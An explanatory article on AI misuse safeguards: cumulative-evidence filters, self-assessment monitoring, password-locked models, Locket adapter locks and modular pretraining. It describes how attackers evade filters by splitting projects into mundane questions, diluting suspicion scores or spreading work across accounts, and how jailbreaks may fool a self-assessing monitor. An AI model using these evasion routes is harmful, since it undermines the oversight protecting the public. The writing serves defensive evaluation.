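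A filter that judges one request at a time ignores most of the evidence from such a project. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to ask each of the project's questions. One question raises the odds that the user is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, which is too low to justify a block. If the evidence from each question is independent, ten questions multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the probability that the user is an attacker rises to 37%. After twelve, it is 84%.

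A user's questions aren't independent. A virology student asks about viruses all term, and after the first few questions, the rest add little evidence of anything except an interest in viruses. A provider that multiplied the evidence from each question would end up suspending the student.

The attacker can also dilute the evidence. If the provider keeps a running suspicion score for each account and lowers it after every innocent request, the attacker can ask about the weather a few times between the questions that raise it. Never lowering the score would prevent this, but people would then build up high scores just by using the service a lot.

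Cyberattacks by AI agents create a similar problem. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Many steps in an intrusion can pass for ordinary security testing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that AI's help throughout an attack is a bigger risk than its ability to write exploits, because it lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A filter that blocks only exploit writing would leave most of that help available.

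### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A monitor that runs after the answer is sent can be slower and more capable than a filter, because no one is waiting for it. It can't undo that answer, but if an attacker's project needs dozens of answers, detecting the project after the fifth still allows the provider to withhold most of them.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

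Self-assessment takes little computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. A separate monitor would have to read a 20,000-token conversation from the beginning. Self-assessment might add a hundred tokens, though each one takes more computation on a large model.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The true catch rate could be lower, because these figures leave out harmful conversations that both methods missed.

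A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking. It is tolerable here because the user doesn't notice a false flag, but 10 million harmless conversations a day would still produce 100,000 of them. Staff can't read that many, so the provider needs the priority scores to decide which conversations they read.

Repeated use makes detection more likely. If an attacker has three conversations that the stronger classifier would flag, and self-assessment has an independent 78% chance of flagging each, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. But an attacker with a disguise that works will keep using it, so the real chance is probably lower. Splitting the task into mundane questions lowers it further, because there may be no single conversation worth flagging.

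Self-assessment uses the same model to answer requests and to filter them, which removes the gap in ability that many disguises exploit. But a prompt that has persuaded the model to answer may also persuade it to give a clean assessment. A provider should therefore measure the catch rate on successful jailbreaks separately before relying on self-assessment to catch them. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, which is better evidence of its value than the 78%. Anthropic has also used it to improve its other classifiers.

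All of this requires records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, but the weapons projects it worries about could last for months, so reviewers may need to keep a summary of earlier flags to connect the beginning of a project with its end. For business customers whose contracts require the provider to retain nothing, Anthropic put Enterprise Frontier Safeguards into public beta in November 2026. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, it flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This should help a company detect a rogue employee or a stolen key, but it will probably help less if the customer is the attacker.

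Tracking accounts also relies on the attacker using one account with one provider. Someone who divides a project among several accounts leaves less evidence in each, and the provider has to link the accounts through payment details or similar clues. If the attacker divides it among several companies' models, no provider has all the evidence.

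## Locking features inside the model instead of filtering prompts

Ana's provider could change the main model so that it refuses to write SQL for her, instead of filtering her requests. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) sorts earlier methods of controlling access inside a language model into three groups: passwords in the prompt, separate components that the provider can add or withhold, and shared weights that can produce more than one behaviour.

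### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. The training data consists of a strong model's answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The researchers wanted to find out whether safety testers could uncover a model's hidden skill, not to sell features.

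Testers who could fine-tune the model usually managed to unlock its hidden skills. For tasks with long answers, such as coding, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the skill. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, even if they had different passwords. For a provider selling features, this is a danger mainly if customers can fine-tune the model.

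He et al. point out three faults in selling features through passwords. The most obvious is that a customer who has bought SQL can give the password to someone who hasn't. The provider could prevent much of this by having its own software add the password after checking the account, and delete it from anything a user types. Another fault is that the provider must fine-tune the whole model again for each new feature.

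The third fault is that locking one feature can damage other abilities. He et al. built password-locked models that refuse when the password is missing. Locking maths in Llama 3 8B cut its SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01 and its general-knowledge score from 0.67 to 0.06, although neither was locked. Adding a second lock could also undo the first. A DeepSeek maths model with both maths and SQL locked still scored 0.35 on maths, compared with 0.40 for the original model.

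Other password methods may harm the model less. In *Secure Your Model*, Tang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) reported that their own password method had no significant effect on the model's original function. He et al. were testing a rival to their own system, so they had less reason to tune the rival carefully.

### How Locket trains a lock

Locket, the system that He and colleagues propose, locks each feature with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider can attach to a model and remove again. Attaching the SQL adapter makes the model refuse SQL requests, and removing it restores the original model. Locket uses no password. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 120 million weights, or 1.7% as many as the model. A different system also called Locket, in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), uses a key token to choose one adapter per request and is meant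 to protect private data.

The training loss for a lock has two parts:

L = L_utility + L_robust

L_utility keeps the model's behaviour the same on ordinary conversation. It measures how far the adapter shifts the model's word probabilities from the original model's on general questions unrelated to any locked feature.

L_robust trains the refusal. For each SQL request x, the developer has a correct answer r and a fixed refusal c, which says that the user isn't authorised. Training on these alone might produce a lock that works only on plainly worded requests. He and colleagues therefore make the task harder by adding a disturbance δ to the model's activations. They choose the δ that does most to make the model answer, by minimising

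−log π(r | x, δ) − log(1 − π(c | x, δ)),

where π(r | x, δ) is the probability that the disturbed model gives the correct answer, and π(c | x, δ) is the probability that it refuses. The size of δ has an upper limit, since a large enough disturbance could make the model do anything. With δ fixed, they adjust the adapter to minimise the same expression with r and c swapped, which makes the model refuse despite the disturbance.

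The search for δ takes 16 small steps and covers the model's input layer and four later layers. Training a lock takes only 100 updates, with two examples in each. A disguise also works by changing the activations, so a lock that withstands the worst small change should withstand many disguises the developer never thought of. This isn't guaranteed, because a disguise can change the activations by more than the limit.

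### Adding locks together

If a new customer has maths, SQL and summarising locked, the model needs three adapters at once. The simplest way to combine them is to add their weights, but each adapter makes the model more likely to refuse in general, as well as to refuse requests for one feature. When He and colleagues added the adapters without correction, the model answered every prompt by repeating "sorry".

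Their correction limits the strength of the sum. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of activations. For each layer, the provider sets a limit based on the strongest single adapter:

limit = τ × max(‖ΔW₁‖₂, …, ‖ΔW_N‖₂)

ΔWᵢ is the weight matrix that lock i adds to that layer, and τ is a strength setting between 0 and 1. If S is the sum of the user's adapters and ‖S‖₂ is above the limit, the software replaces S with

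S × limit / ‖S‖₂.

Suppose the provider has only two locks, and each stretches activations along up to three directions. The directions represent refusing in general, refusing maths and refusing SQL. In this simple case, the spectral norm is the largest number in the row. With τ = 0.8, the limit is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

| | General refusal | Maths | SQL | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths lock | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
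| SQL lock | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum after scaling by 2.4 / 5 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2.4 |

The scaling reduces general refusal from 5 to 2.4, so the model should stop refusing everything, but it also halves the parts specific to maths and SQL. If τ is too low, the locks stop working, and if it is too high, the model refuses permitted requests.

In a test of locking three of four features, seven of eight standard merging methods made the DeepSeek maths model refuse nearly everything, and the eighth failed to lock the features. With the correction, Locket's method locked all three and left the fourth at its original score.

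The right strength for a lock can be hard to guess. According to the model card for a summarising lock posted by the account ttttonyhe, the default setting made the model refuse only a small fraction of dialogues. The developers had to try several values to find one that worked.

### Results without an attacker

He and colleagues tested all 15 possible locked sets of their four features. They also tried eight features on one model and three locked sets on a larger model. The table shows the highest score on any locked feature, where 0 means complete refusal, and the largest drop in any unlocked feature's score.

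| Model | Locked sets tested | Highest locked score | Largest fall in an unlocked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek maths, 7B, four features | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B, four features | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek maths, 7B, eight features | 8 of 255 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3, 70B, four features | 3 of 15 | 0 | 0.06 |

The paper gives these losses as at most 7% with four features and 15% with eight, but the figures are percentage points. The 7-point loss is a fall in Llama's maths score from 0.28 to 0.21, or a quarter. The 15-point loss is a fall in the philosophy score from 0.49 to 0.34, or nearly a third.

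Llama's loss happened when general knowledge and SQL were locked, probably because general knowledge overlaps with maths. He and colleagues' model card for a later release supports this explanation. It defines general knowledge without the maths subjects, and locking that feature leaves the DeepSeek model's maths score at 0.43, against 0.42 before. A provider can therefore avoid some of the damage by defining its features more carefully, although the card gives no figures for Llama.

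With eight features, the model began to answer some questions on locked features. When six were locked, it still scored 0.12 on history, compared with 0.54 originally. If its accuracy on the questions it answered was unchanged, it answered about 22% of the history questions. This was a hard test because five of the eight features came from the same exam collection. But it covered only eight locked sets, each adding one feature to the last, and results on the other 247 could be better or worse.

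All eight scores fell to 0 when every feature was locked, but a model that refused every request would also score 0. No unlocked feature was left to test, so this result can't show whether the locks worked properly.

The researchers also chose each τ using 100 examples from each test set. Since the test sets have thousands of examples, this probably inflates the results only slightly.

### Results under attack

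He et al. attacked the locks with four automated methods. One fills the prompt with worked examples, one searches for strings of characters that weaken the refusal, and the other two use a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. They tried each method on nine pairings of a model with a single locked feature, for 36 tests in total.

Attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against Locket. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against password-locking in nine of the 36 tests. The strongest attack had a success rate of 68% to 97% against password-locking and 3% to 5% against Locket.

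An attack counted as successful if the model's response contained no refusal phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This measure wrongly counts nonsense as a success and misses responses that begin with "Sorry" but then solve the problem. Locket trains the model to begin its refusals with "Sorry", so the second error could make the lock look stronger than it is. Since the maths and general-knowledge questions have known answers, the researchers could have checked how many the attacked model got right.

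All of these attacks targeted single locks, but merging locks can weaken them. In the example above, the part specific to SQL fell from 1 to 0.48, and with six features locked, the real locks leaked even without an attack. A prompt that fails against the SQL lock alone might therefore succeed against the merged version. The same attacks need repeating on models with several features locked.

The 70-billion-parameter model was not tested against attacks. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, none of the locks was tested by people trying to break it. A 5% success rate for attacks may be low enough for SQL, where Ana gains little from one free query in twenty, but it would be too high for a weapons filter unless the answers that got through were useless.

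### Removing the ability instead of refusing

Locket leaves the locked skill inside the model and adds a refusal on top. A more thorough method is to keep the skill in a part of the model that the provider can switch off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a new model. During training, texts on virology always update the virology module but only sometimes update the shared core. Each layer then computes

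output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + … + m_N E_N(h).

Here h is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the user may use that subject and 0 otherwise. The provider can read m from its permission table, so one training run with four modules covers 16 permission sets.

The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject's texts, and covering five permission sets took a fifth as much training. The modules kept their performance when all were switched on, whereas added adapters generally got worse when more than one was active. When half the training texts had no labels, the shared model learned much more of the restricted material under the ordinary approach than under this one.

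The removal isn't complete. In a test on children's stories, the model predicted text about one removed topic roughly as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training, because general language skills carry over. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete tasks, and tested no model larger than 5 billion parameters. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

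A provider would have to choose the modules before training its main model, so this method suits long-term restrictions on subjects such as virology better than a changing list of paid features. It probably wouldn't work for summarising, which a model can learn from almost any text.

Two other methods from 2026 change the model while it runs. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) adjusts a model's activations according to the user's permissions, so two hospital employees can ask about the same document and receive different details. A pass-or-block filter can't give partial answers like these. At most 2.5% of answers leaked restricted information. However, the method trains separate settings for each permission state, so it would need a great many settings if customers could combine features freely.

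*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits how much of a model's internal computation each request can use. The system still needs a signal, computed when the request arrives, to set that limit. If the right limit depends on the request's content, something has to classify the request first.

### Comparing locks with detectors

The choice for Ana's provider is between Locket and a filter with one detector per feature and a table of permissions.

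| | Detectors and a permission table | Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Training for N features | N detectors, or one model with N scores | N adapters, plus tuning the strength of merged sets |
| Delay | About 38 milliseconds per request for a small embedding filter | About 1 second at login to attach an adapter |
| When a customer buys a feature | Change one entry in the table | Merge the remaining locks again |
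| When the main model changes | Keep the detectors, unless they are linear probes | Retrain every lock |

Locket's delay is easy to accept when a user logs in and sends 30 requests, since a prompt filter would add slightly more delay in total. It matters much more on a machine where each request comes from a different customer, because the machine could have to attach different adapters whenever the set of locked features changes. He et al. measured no slowdown once the adapters were attached, and suggest that existing serving software could choose adapters for each request. They didn't test a busy service where many customers with different locks share one model.

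Detectors are easier to repair than locks. A provider can retrain the SQL detector without affecting customers who have bought SQL. With Locket, a repair can affect everyone, because the limit on the merged weights depends on the strongest of all the locks. If the repaired SQL lock in the example has a spectral norm of 4 instead of 2, the limit rises from 2.4 to 3.2, and a customer with only maths locked now gets the maths lock at its full strength of 3 instead of 2.4. That customer might start getting refusals on permitted requests because of a repair to a feature they have already bought. The provider could keep the old limit, but the new SQL lock might then be too weak. Either way, the provider has to retest more than the SQL lock.

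Locket's main advantage is that the lock is part of the model that answers the request, so users can't exploit a gap in ability between a separate filter and the model by disguising a request. The lock may still fail to recognise a disguised SQL request.

Locket shares one weakness with filters. If a forgotten route to the model skips the step that attaches the adapters, every feature is available. Anthropic's contractor platforms skipped the biology classifiers in a similar way. Password-locking and removable modules are safer in this respect because a feature stays locked until the software adds the password or switches on the module.

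The two designs were tested in different settings. Anthropic tested its classifiers on real traffic and against people trying to break them, but the classifiers covered weapons, not paid features. He and colleagues tested Locket on the kind of features a company might sell, but each benchmark question involved only one feature. Nobody knows how Locket would handle Ana's request for a summary and a SQL query. It might refuse the whole request, write only the summary, or write both.

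Benchmark scores are also too coarse to detect the small error rates that matter in a live service. He and colleagues count a score within five points of the original as nearly unchanged. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of permitted requests would easily meet that standard, but providers try to keep such errors below 0.1%.

No published study seems to have compared a feature lock with a prompt filter on the same requests. Roland and colleagues argue that classifiers leave the underlying ability in place and are open to attack, but they don't test any classifiers. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because He and colleagues have released their code and use public datasets. A researcher could train four small detectors on the same data, add mixed requests, and run the same attacks against both systems with several features locked. The useful measures would be how many locked questions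 the attacker gets answered correctly and how many permitted requests each system refuses.
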